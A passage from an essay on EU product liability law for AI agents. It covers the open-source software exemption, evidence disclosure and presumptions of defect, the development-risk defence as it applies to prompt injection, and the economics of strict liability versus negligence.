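Liability law may slowly improve the data. Member states must publish their higher courts' final judgments under the Product Liability Directive, and the European Commission must collect them in a public database, though settled cases will not appear there. The Commission must also report by December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether product liability insurance is available. The directive can let an insurer that has compensated an injured person take over that person's claim against the manufacturer. Insurers would then have a reason to investigate which vendor's product failed, and more money than most victims to spend on the investigation.

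### Would liability deter open-source work?

The Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Putting such software in a public repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market. The exclusion exists because a volunteer who publishes a free connector earns nothing from it and could not pay for a large accident. Many volunteers might stop publishing if they had to fear lawsuits, and everyone would lose the benefit of their work.

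A company that builds that connector into a commercial product becomes liable for the connector's defects. This fits Calabresi's principle fairly well, because the company can test the connector or restrict what it may do, and has income to pay damages. The company also chose to rely on a stranger's code, though it may not understand that code as well as the person who wrote it.

The boundary is less clear for businesses that give software away. Supplying it in exchange for personal data counts as commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. Januschewsky doubts that a free tool on a company's own website would qualify for the exemption. The same doubt could apply to an open model that a developer publishes to attract customers to its paid service. Some open models have licences that restrict their use, so they may not meet the definition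 of open-source software.

### Can a victim prove what caused the harm?

A victim of a hijacked agent may not know which model the agent used, what the attacker wrote or why the safeguards failed. The companies that do know have strong reasons not to disclose it. Liability could therefore have little effect on vendors, because victims would struggle to prove their claims.

Under the directive, a claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can help. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. The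 directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that might make this help easier to obtain.

These rules cannot recover evidence that nobody kept. If the agent's logging was off, the court may have only the deleted files and the vendor's general test results. The preamble extends the presumption of a defect to products that cannot record their own operation, but only where another law requires such recording. A general duty to keep basic logs of what agents do would help both victims and honest vendors.

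### Attacks that no reasonable defence would stop

Some attacks would succeed against any agent useful enough to sell. Making the vendor pay for these attacks cannot give it a way to stop them, and might keep a valuable product off the market. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unattractive.

Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer is liable for harm from an attack only if the product was less safe than the public was entitled to expect. Manufacturers also have a defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge available at the time could not have revealed the defect. Covington lists nine countries that have kept this defence or plan to, including Germany and the Netherlands, while Finland's draft does not include it. The defence might cover a new kind of attack, but it is unlikely to help with prompt injection in general, because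 the test is whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and researchers have been publishing such attacks for years. A vendor who argues that nobody can fully fix the model would have to do so when disputing what safety the public was entitled to expect, rather than under this defence.

Limits outside the model can contain an attack that the model cannot resist. A court should therefore ask both whether the model could have resisted the attack and whether the whole system limited the harm.

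Some losses will remain even after everyone has done this. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that strict liability can still be useful here, because it affects how much of an activity a company undertakes as well as how carefully it acts. A vendor that must pay for unavoidable losses will include them in its price, and customers who gain little from a risky agent will stop using it. Under negligence, a careful vendor pays nothing, so its price leaves out the remaining losses and the victims bear them. The case for strict liability is weaker if the agent also greatly benefits people who do not pay for it, because a higher price would then discourage some uses that are worth the risk.
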